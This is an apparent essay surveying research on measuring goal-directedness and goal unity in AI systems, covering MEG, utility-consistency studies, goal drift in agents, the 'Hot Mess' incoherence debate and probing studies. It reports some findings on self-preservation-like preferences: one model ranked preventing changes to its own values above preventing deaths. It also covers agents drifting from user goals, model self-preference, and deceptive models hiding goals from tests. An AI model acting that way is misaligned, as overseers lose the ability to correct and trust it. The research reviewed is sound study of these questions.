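Scores are in *nats*, and 0.69 nats make one bit. A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 0.69, because the prediction is then perfect. A mouse that takes it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The score of the mouse that takes it 90% of the time is exactly the number of nats saved per dot by describing Dennett's picture as stripes when one dot in ten is wrong, so MEG can be seen as a measure of how strong such a pattern is.

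A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding cheese so reliably is not accidental either, though they mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score. Multiplying *U* by 2 does not change the score, since halving β compensates. A system always scores 0 for outcomes it cannot affect.

The total score can rise with the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten independent choices like this one and always chooses the cheese scores 6.9, so a higher score in a longer task doesn't by itself show a stronger disposition towards the goal.

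### A mouse that changes its mind at night

Suppose another mouse always seeks cheese by day and always avoids it by night, and the experimenter runs as many trials by day as by night. If *U* depends only on cheese, the predicted probability *p* of going to the cheese must be the same day and night. The average log probability of the mouse's actual choices is then ½ ln *p* + ½ ln(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is ½, which is the same as random guessing, so the score is 0.

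If *U* also depends on the time, so that getting cheese is worth 1 by day and −1 by night, it predicts every choice perfectly and the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues allow utility functions to depend on such background facts. They give the example of a system that takes instructions, whose goal-directedness shows fully only if the utility function can depend on the instruction.

| Mouse | *U* depends on cheese | *U* depends on cheese and time |
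|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Takes cheese 90% of the time, day and night | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Always takes cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always takes it by day, never by night | 0 | 0.69 |

A score of 0 for one end is therefore not evidence that a system has no ends. The mouse whose end changes at night behaves just as predictably as the one that always takes the cheese.

A middling score is ambiguous in a similar way. If the experimenter ran nine trials by day for every one at night, the mouse that changes at night would take the cheese in 90% of trials and score 0.37 for cheese, the same as the mouse that simply lapses one time in ten. Letting *U* depend on the time raises the first mouse's score to 0.69 and leaves the second's at 0.37. Comparing a mouse's scores with and without this dependence can therefore show whether its inconsistent behaviour is systematic.

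It is less clear whether the mouse has one goal or two. "Cheese by day and no cheese by night" counts mathematically as a single utility function, but Shah objected that for any behaviour there is a utility function that fits it. MacDermott and colleagues accept that this could give any system without randomness the highest possible score. So a high score means little if the experimenter added variables until she got one. A good check is to test the function on new behaviour. "No cheese by night" predicts what the mouse will do tomorrow night, but a function that lists what the mouse wanted on each past trial predicts nothing about the next.

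Both habits might also serve a single end. Perhaps an owl watches the cheese at night, and the mouse wants to eat without being eaten. As long as the owl comes only at night, a utility function that depends on the owl predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than one that depends on the time. The experimenter can separate them by bringing the owl by day. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their score has this limitation because it covers only the situations the system actually meets. They suggest that testing systems in altered situations, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from ends that merely correlate with them.

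Their own experiments show how behaviour can suggest too narrow a goal. A simulated agent had to cross a windy grid next to a cliff to reach a goal area. As the researchers enlarged this area from one square to three, the best strategy's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of a goal. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9. But when a program searched for the utility function that gave the highest score, the score stayed between about 32 and 36. The best strategy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted it better than the one the researchers had used to define the task. An observer might therefore conclude that the agent wanted only those squares, unless they saw what it did when those squares were unavailable.

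In some cases, the score also can't separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for that state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. If money is the only way to get to Lisbon, a woman saving for the trip will score at least as high for money as for Lisbon. With Kenton and colleagues' method, we could tell the difference by giving her a free ticket.

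In return, MEG avoids a problem with the causal test. That test, from Kenton and colleagues, requires the researcher to label some variables as *mechanisms*, which determine how the other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse can count as an agent with these labels but not without them, although the causes are essentially the same in both cases.

### The case that no such measure is objective

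In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that a better formula cannot fix these problems. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model researchers used to describe it.

One of their arguments concerns *granularity*, or how finely one describes a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. One can add a further condition to any description of a goal and ask whether that was part of the goal too.

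Experiments can answer some of these questions. If the mouse runs just as fast to a different piece of cheese, it wasn't after the first piece in particular, and if a full mouse ignores cheese, hunger probably contributed to the behaviour. Nobody can test every possible condition, and some questions, such as whether the mouse wants legal ownership of the cheese, probably have no answer. Goals are therefore imprecise, but some claims about them are still false, such as that the mouse wants to get away from the cheese.

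Another argument concerns several agents. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, so the first mouse's best move depends on how the second chooses, which depends on how the second expects the first to choose. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that solutions to such problems quickly become impossible to compute with known methods as the number of possible decisions grows.

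This objection is serious in practice, because the AI systems that people most want to measure interact with people and with one another. It is weaker as an objection to objectivity. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, even though nobody has calculated the answer. Researchers could also measure how a mouse behaves with one fixed opponent, although its score might change with a different one.

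They also argue that a system's environment partly determines its goals. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without being aware that it is looking for cheese. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. If so, we can't always tell a system's goal from its internal state alone. This seems right, but a fact can depend on the surroundings and still be objective. Davidson gave the example of sunburn. You can't tell whether the sun caused a burn by examining the skin alone, but there is still a fact about whether it did.

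### The thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and counted the task as the network's goal. They then trained another program, a *probe*, to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance once there was enough data, and a more flexible probe did no better. They concluded that networks don't encode goals directly, because different weights can serve the same goal.

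The last point is correct, and an example shows why it makes raw weights hard to read. Suppose a network has one input *x* and two middle units, one that multiplies *x* by 2 and another that multiplies it by 3. The output adds 5 times the first result to 7 times the second, which makes 31*x*. Swapping the two units changes the list of weights from 2, 3, 5, 7 to 3, 2, 7, 5, but the output is still 31*x*. Larger networks have a huge number of such rearrangements, and a probe that reads the weights in order gets a different input for each one.

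But in this example, anyone can recover the 31 by multiplying and adding the weights, so the information was there, and reading the weights as a plain list was a poor way to find it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of probe might explain the failure, but they think the matching result with the more flexible probe suggests a deeper reason. However, both probes could easily have failed because they were given the same unsuitable input.

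An easier way to tell the networks apart is to run them. If the tasks require different answers, each network should do better at the task it learned than at the other. The networks therefore differed in what they were disposed to do, even if a probe couldn't detect the difference from their weights.

These networks also only sort points into two groups. They don't act on an environment or recover from disturbances, so they barely count as goal-directed in the minimal sense. Other researchers have trained probes on *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it runs, and a failure with weights doesn't show that those probes will fail. Rajcic and Søgaard cite the study of mouse neurons that track progress as evidence that an animal need not represent a goal to reach it. But the same study found neurons that carried information about the steps still to come.

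The experiment is a good reason not to expect a simple probe to find goals in raw weights. It can't support the claim that nobody can measure goals objectively, because the failure of one method is only weak evidence that others will fail.

As an alternative to the existing measures, Rajcic and Søgaard suggest observing several agents in realistic simulations. This would be more informative than observing a mouse with two choices, but whoever runs the simulation would still have to decide what counts as persistence and which results to record, which are the choices Rajcic and Søgaard object to in the existing measures.

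They are also less opposed to measurement than their title suggests, and accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and work in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG shows how much evidence of goal-directedness a chosen set of variables provides, and that a low score may only mean that the researchers left out the variable that mattered. The two groups disagree mainly about whether there is any fact about a system's goal-directedness for which this could be evidence.

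### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different route in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice someone has to make, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

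A system's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. If someone feels her way with a stick, the stick can be counted as part of her or as part of her surroundings. If a computer program makes random choices, the random number generator can be counted as inside or outside the system. Whether something is the source of its actions also depends on which variables one includes, and Kenton and colleagues say the same of their own test. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of outputting 20 degrees, so some further principle has to rule out trivial goals. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

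Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a train passenger's speed may be 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and zero relative to her seat, and both figures are objective. Similarly, the mouse that changes at night scores 0 in a frame that includes only cheese and 0.69 in one that includes the time, but anyone who uses the same frame will get the same score.

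Physicists have rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, and some quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency, and they leave even a precise definition of a frame to future work. Without such rules and a definition, two researchers who use different frames may be unable to tell whether they disagree.

One way to choose a frame is to prefer the one that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour. If that is a good principle, the choice is not arbitrary. For example, a mouse may look random in a frame that leaves out the time of day but be perfectly predictable in one that includes it, so the second frame is better for predicting where the mouse will go. Two frames may sometimes tie, as Dennett expected, but that doesn't make all frames equally good.

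### Intervening on the goal

Behaviour alone may not show how a system produces it. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. The machine could keep returning to a topic as if it had a plan, while only looking up each reply. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) therefore proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". The tests are meant for systems ranging from simple dynamical systems to language models.

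A system can store a goal without stabilising it. A thermostat stores its set point, since turning the dial from 20 to 17 makes the system maintain a lower temperature just as well. It does not stabilise the set point, because it does not turn the dial back. If someone crosses "butter" off a shopper's list while she isn't looking, she may remember that she wanted butter and buy it anyway, so her goal survives damage to one record of it. A marble in a bowl has no such record, and one can change where it settles only by moving or reshaping the bowl. Block's machine has no such record either, because changing its apparent plan would mean rewriting a large part of its list.

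One could do the same with an AI agent that keeps notes. Suppose its notes contain the instruction to find a passenger a flight to Leeds, and an experimenter changes "Leeds" to "Lisbon". If the agent then looks for flights to Lisbon just as competently, the note was storing its goal. If it compares the note with the passenger's original message and corrects it, the agent also stabilises the goal. If it keeps looking for flights to Leeds and leaves the note unchanged, the information that guides it is somewhere else.

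As with the probes, a negative result would be hard to interpret, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong part, or the information may be spread over many parts. A positive result doesn't depend on fitting a utility function to past behaviour, since the experimenter predicts new behaviour from a change she made. But a system can have a goal in the minimal sense without storing it, as the bacterium shows.

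Intervention could also help show whether the mouse that seeks cheese by day and avoids it by night has a single goal, as its choices are perfectly predicted by a single utility function. If silencing some neurons stopped the mouse from seeking cheese by day but left it avoiding cheese just as reliably by night, the two habits would have at least partly separate mechanisms. If changing one group of neurons reversed both habits, so that the mouse avoided cheese by day and sought it by night, there would be a better case that it had a single goal all along.

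## How unified the goals of language models are

Researchers have looked for all four kinds of unity in language models, but usually one at a time and in different models, so we can infer little about the others from a good result for one. Many of the models they tested are more than a year old.

### Whether preferences fit together

A model with no settled preferences should contradict itself when asked about enough pairs of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

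They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a parrot's average utility is 1 higher than a goldfish's. If both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 92% of the time, and if both are 1, about 76%. The better this formula predicts the model's choices, the more those choices resemble a single ranking.

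The predictions improved as models grew. For the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1%, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss. A trader using a money pump would therefore find few cycles to exploit.

The utilities of larger models also had some of the structure that planning requires. Larger models valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results than smaller models did. They tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good outcome, and this tendency disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

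Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in the language models they studied. Their results are good evidence that the models' answers are consistent with one another, but weaker evidence that the models have goals, because choosing between two sentences does not bring about what either describes. A woman might always say she would rather cure Alzheimer's disease than win a million dollars, but never try to do either.

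The method can also hide inconsistency. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and added up the answers. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it picks each outcome half the time, so the fitted function represents it as having no preference, even though its choice depends on the order.

### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities remained stable when the prompt changed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did under translation into seven languages, changes to phrasing, capitalisation and option labels, and the addition of unrelated text at the start of the prompt.

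Later tests have had more mixed results. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studied choices between a short-term and a long-term option in 30 models. It counted a choice as a preference only if the choice stayed the same when the options swapped places and when their labels changed from a/b to x/y. Most models were almost perfectly stable under new labels at some time horizons, but several model families were less stable at others. Changing the scenario, for example by making the decision-maker the head of a household, changed some models' results by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others.

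A model's choice can stay the same when a question is reworded but change when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. If a treatment will save 200 of 600 patients, then 400 will die, but people tend to take more risks when the outcome is described as deaths. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that the choice of description affected the answers of all seven models it tested. It then replaced its fixed templates with conversational wording for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average shift towards risk, on the paper's measure, was 0.363 with either wording. Answers differed much more between the two descriptions than between repeated runs of the same one. A model that reliably prefers the safe treatment under one description and the risky treatment under the other has no consistent ranking of the treatments.

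### The same choice in a different task

Trhlik and colleagues had models choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as "has better vibes" and "has a higher life expectancy". For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%).

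Another experiment used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The overall rankings were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, and the ranks of world events such as nuclear war hardly changed. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the changes were larger for outcomes involving human lives and animals. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's task was a school essay, preventing a change to the AI's own values or design ranked above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions. It ranked higher for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other tasks.

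The exchange rates were even less stable. An exchange rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, so an outcome with a utility of 6 is worth three outcomes with a utility of 2. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. This somewhat overstates the instability, because noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. Between two tasks, the rate typically differed by a factor of about 1.55.

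Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of preferences, one for each context. The changes between contexts were at least partly systematic. For example, all five models favoured countries of the Global South more when writing the video script. These models are therefore more like the mouse whose goal changes at night than like a mouse that chooses at random.

It is harder to say whether the preferences change. A ghostwriter who cares about the same things throughout might still choose different examples for a school essay and a video script because she expects different audiences. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish adapting to an audience from a real change of preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the models they tested, and Llama-3.1-8B was the least. This is some evidence against expecting more capable models to be more unified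 across situations, though five models from four companies can't establish a trend.

### Keeping to a goal during a long task

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies whether agents drift from their goals. It defines *goal drift* as a tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when the environment offers competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means.

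Suppose a user tells an agent to invest in companies with low emissions, but the agent must first raise capital by trading for profit. If it keeps trading for profit once it has the capital, it may have drifted from the user's goal. Measuring this drift requires comparing the agent with a baseline agent that never had to raise capital, because the baseline agent would also make some bad investments.

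All the agents tested drifted more from the goal when a long task required them to adapt and when something pressured them to abandon the goal. More and less capable agents also differed greatly in how well they kept to the goal. The tests date from spring 2025, so they don't cover newer models.

Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more susceptible to *pattern-matching* further into the context. After a hundred profitable trades, another profitable trade is a natural continuation of the text, whatever the agent was instructed to do. The agent may then be acting more from something like habit than from a loss of interest in its goal. Its instruction is usually still in the context, but has less influence on what it does. An experimenter could check this by repeating the instruction just before a late decision. If the agent went back to investing in low-emission companies,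 it could still follow the goal, and had drifted because it failed to use information it had.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same code, argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. An agent might inherit drift through pattern-matching. If a strong agent takes over a job from a weaker one, the transcript it receives may contain dozens of actions that depart from the instruction, and the stronger agent may continue the pattern. Switching to a better model mid-task would then not necessarily restore the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* also cites Backlund and Petersson's Vending-Bench (2025), a simulation in which models managed a vending machine and even capable ones could fail catastrophically over long runs.

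### Thirty answers to the same question

A stricter test of whether a goal holds across situations is to repeat exactly the same situation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repetition to ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. They divided a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average of many runs is from the right answer, and *variance* is how much the runs scatter around their average:

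error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10 and four runs give 11, 11, 13 and 13. The average is 12, so the squared bias is 4. Every run is 1 away from the average, so the variance is 1. The error is the sum of the two, 5, and the error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, 0.2. A model that always answered 12 would score 0, and one whose answers varied but averaged 10 would score 1.

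The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Their tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would object to being switched off. The researchers based the error for software repairs on which unit tests the repaired program passed. They used a version of the formula that works with probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

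They collected at least 30 samples per question in most experiments, with new random numbers each time. For GPQA and MMLU they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variation in those tests came from the input.

The most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Questions that need long reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected.

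This comparison controls for the difficulty of the question, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. On a given question, a short argument might make only one wrong answer plausible, while a long argument could make three plausible. Long attempts would then give more varied answers even if thinking for longer had no effect on the model.

In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on every group of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.

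Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged and bias stayed the same, as expected from theory. If the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.03, averaging three independent answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5. Averaging is easy with exam questions, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

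### What the ratio can hide

Error-incoherence says what a model's errors are like, and nothing about how large or frequent they are. A model can therefore improve in every way and get a worse score:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Newer model | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The newer model has a quarter of the older model's error and its answers scatter less, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. Hägele and colleagues recognise that a model can have fewer errors and higher error-incoherence, and they consider it an advantage that the measure separates the two. Still, many readers would take "more incoherent" to mean that the newer model is more erratic.

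*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this its main objection. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would be almost perfectly incoherent on this measure, which shouldn't reassure anyone. A broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent, as would a rock. A commenter replied that the measure is meant for very capable systems, so its classification of rocks doesn't matter. That is a fair answer about rocks, but the newer model in the table is the kind of system the measure is meant for.

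The ratio can also miss a goal that a model pursues consistently *within* each run. Suppose an agent is supposed to find the cheapest flight, but it looks for the shortest flight in half of its runs and the most comfortable one in the other half. Much of its error would count as variance, even if it competently pursued a single wrong goal in each run.

The goal a language model happens to adopt in its first few sentences stays in its context and can guide the rest of the run. The commenter who defended the measure thought an agent that picks its goal at random would be unstable, because it would probably pick a different one the next time. This is plausible if the agent keeps no record of its goal.

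Acting randomly can also be the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chose the same move would soon lose, so a perfect player varies her moves randomly. Another commenter pointed out that the measure could count such play as incoherent, however well it served the player's goal. Her goal, like the darts player's, stays the same even though her results vary.

### Optimisers and measure zero

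Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent failures. A language model is a dynamical system, and they claim that the systems that optimise a fixed *loss* (a number that measures how far a system is from doing what it should) have *measure zero* among all dynamical systems. A set has measure zero if it takes up no share of the space it is in, as a line takes up none of the area of a square, so a point picked at random has no chance of being in the set.

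*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models produce grammatical English. Training changes the weights step by step in whatever direction improves the results, so it can reach systems that a random choice would never find.

This reply defeats any argument that goes straight from measure zero to "unlikely". It also matters how strictly one defines an optimiser. Suppose a system has two variables that follow the rule

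d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *ay*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *y*

where *a* and *b* are numbers between −1 and 1. The system takes the steepest path down some loss only if *a* = *b*. Those values form a line across the square of possible values, so steepest descent does have measure zero here. But the loss ½(*x*² + *y*²) changes at the rate −*x*² − *y*² + (*a* + *b*)*xy*. Because *a* + *b* is between −2 and 2, this rate is negative everywhere except at *x* = *y* = 0. Every system in the square therefore keeps reducing that loss and approaches its lowest point, even though almost none of them takes the steepest path.

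Systems that steadily approach a goal may be a tiny fraction of all systems with thousands of variables. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that the number of constraints needed for steady progress often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is a better argument than the measure-zero one because it is about how hard it is to train an optimiser. But AI companies are trying hard to train systems that finish long tasks, and whether they succeed is an empirical question.

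Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks did better, and their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. According to the critical post, the smaller networks failed from lack of ability, not because they had a different goal, so the experiment is little evidence about whether capable systems will have the wrong goals. This seems right, but the experiment shows that networks trained to optimise can come closer to doing so as they get larger.

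Long tasks also make inconsistency more likely, because variance builds up unless something corrects it. If each of 100 steps adds an independent error with variance *v*, the total variance is 100*v*. If the system also removes half of the remaining error at every step, the variance never exceeds about 1.33*v*, however long the task. A thermostat corrects its errors like this, and so can a software agent that runs tests after each change. The length of a task therefore matters less when the agent can detect and undo its mistakes.

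### Other objections, and what the authors conceded

According to the critical post, the paper's abstract emphasises the results selectively. The abstract mentions "several settings" in which larger models were more incoherent, but in most of the experiments that varied model size, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell. With Gemma 3, for example, it fell as model size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The post's author softened his summary after a commenter pointed out results that didn't fit it.

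A more important objection is that the measure can't rule out deception. A model that hid its goals would behave well while researchers tested it, so its few errors might look random. The commenter who defended the paper replied that a system with strong abilities and a wrong goal should usually fail the same way each time, because it would know the best way to pursue that goal. Finding mostly variance would then be weak evidence that a model isn't such a system. This reply works only for a system that pursues its goal openly during the test, because a deceptive one wouldn't produce those consistent failures.

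Another commenter thought it obvious that harder tasks produce more mistakes and therefore more variance. This objection is less convincing, because people can all make the same mistake on a hard question, as they do with a good trick question. Measurement was needed to show that the models' wrong answers would differ from one another.

The paper also reports a survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. One commenter observed that the survey's questions don't distinguish having many unrelated goals from undermining oneself. Someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment is undermining herself, but someone with many unrelated goals need not be, even though one fixed utility function can't easily describe her. People may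 judge a thermostat to be more coherent than Google only because it has fewer goals.

In a reply to the post, the researchers agreed with some of the criticism. They said the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also named two kinds of coherence they hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single transcript are consistent with one another. The airline's agent has the second kind. The researchers also accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

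The blog post now uses the term "error incoherence", and a heading that the critical post quoted as "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" now reads "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". The blog post also warns that the method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can establish about open-ended or hidden goals. It still says that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. The experiments give this claim some support for mid-2025 models on tasks with known answers, and much less for far more capable systems.

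### Goals inside the network

A model's behaviour can vary from run to run while something inside it stays the same. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for something that stays the same inside one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

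The model did better on easier grids. On average, 97% of its moves were the best available on 7 by 7 grids, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's success didn't depend on the goal being in a particular corner.

In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, leaving the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys are useful in games, and that this competed with the instruction. The key was hardly a rival goal, since the model still reached the goal square in 99% of these runs, but the result shows how an association from training can interfere with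 a goal given in the prompt.

The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations. From activations recorded before the model began to reason, a probe identified the contents of a given square about 70% of the time. It placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover, but the next move was easier to predict. Another probe predicted the next move 66% of the time after reasoning, compared with 42% before. Before reasoning, that probe also predicted the next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

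These activations carried information about the goal square's location and the model's future moves. The location information alone is weak evidence that the model has a goal, because the prompt already includes that location. The information about future moves is better evidence, because the prompt doesn't contain those moves.

Arghal and colleagues also suggest that some bad moves were reasonable given the model's inaccurate internal map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the grid decoded from the model. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so an inaccurate map would make many mistakes look sensible. The real grid generally predicted the model's moves better than the decoded grid did, although the decoded grid's predictions improved when the researchers allowed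 for several possible positions of the goal and the agent.

To test whether the information guides the model, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once and at certain positions in the text, and they leave the causal question open. So far, there is better evidence that GPT-OSS-20B represents its goal than that this representation steers it.

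An earlier study of a much simpler network had more success with interventions. In "Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found parts of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly control where the network went by changing those parts.

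The researchers described the network as having several context-dependent goals. One could also describe it as having a single complicated goal, like the mouse that changes at night. But the researchers could weaken the network's tendency to go to the cheese and leave it heading for the corner, which suggests that the two tendencies had at least partly separate mechanisms. The network still pursued each goal in mazes it had never seen. This result shows only that training can produce goals like these, since the network was not a language model.

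### Which part of a model has the goal

The fourth kind of unity requires a single bearer, and the studies described so far don't all test the same candidate. Mazeika and colleagues combined thousands of answers, each of which a separate run could produce, so no single run had to contain the whole ranking. All the runs shared the same weights, so the ranking describes how the weights are disposed to respond to many short prompts. Goal drift happens within a single run of an agent, so if the agent starts to pursue profit, its context has changed but its weights have not.

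A character is a third candidate. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models favour themselves when judging AI systems, and whether this depends on what the prompt says about the model's identity. Across three rewordings of the instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average scores were between 0.87 and 0.98 with one identity cue and between 0.43 and 0.45 with the other, where 0.5 would mean no preference for Gemini. The high scores presumably belong to the true cue. The preference for Gemini persisted when the instructions were reworded and disappeared when the identity cue changed, although the weights were the same throughout, so it seems to belong to the character that the prompt sets up.

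If a model role-plays many characters at once, as Shanahan suggests, it is hard to say even which character it is playing. In his example, the game of twenty questions, a person who plays honestly thinks of an object at the start and keeps to it. A language model may answer every question consistently without having chosen an object, and if someone regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies. Similarly, several goals may fit everything a character has said early in a conversation, and the model may not have selected one.

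Role-play also makes it unclear whether a goal belongs to anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) think it is unclear whether a model that follows an instruction to play a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. They compare models with animals. If a dog whines at the door, we can guess what it believes because we know roughly what dogs want. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and both can change with the prompt. In ordinary conversation, we also can't compare what it says with what it does, since all it does is produce text. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest that agents that act through tools may provide clearer evidence.

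Chalmers's proposal, that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory, fits an agent's task better than the other candidates do. Suppose the airline's agent is halfway through finding the stranded passenger a flight. An engineer could change one thing at a time:

| Change | If the search for a flight continues | If it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights, same context and files | The goal doesn't depend on one set of weights | The original weights were necessary |
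| New instance, same weights, context and files | The goal doesn't depend on one instance | Something was lost in the handover |
| A brusque character instead of a courteous one | The goal doesn't depend on the character | The goal came with the character |
| Same weights, empty context and files | The weights supply the goal by themselves | The goal depended on the record |

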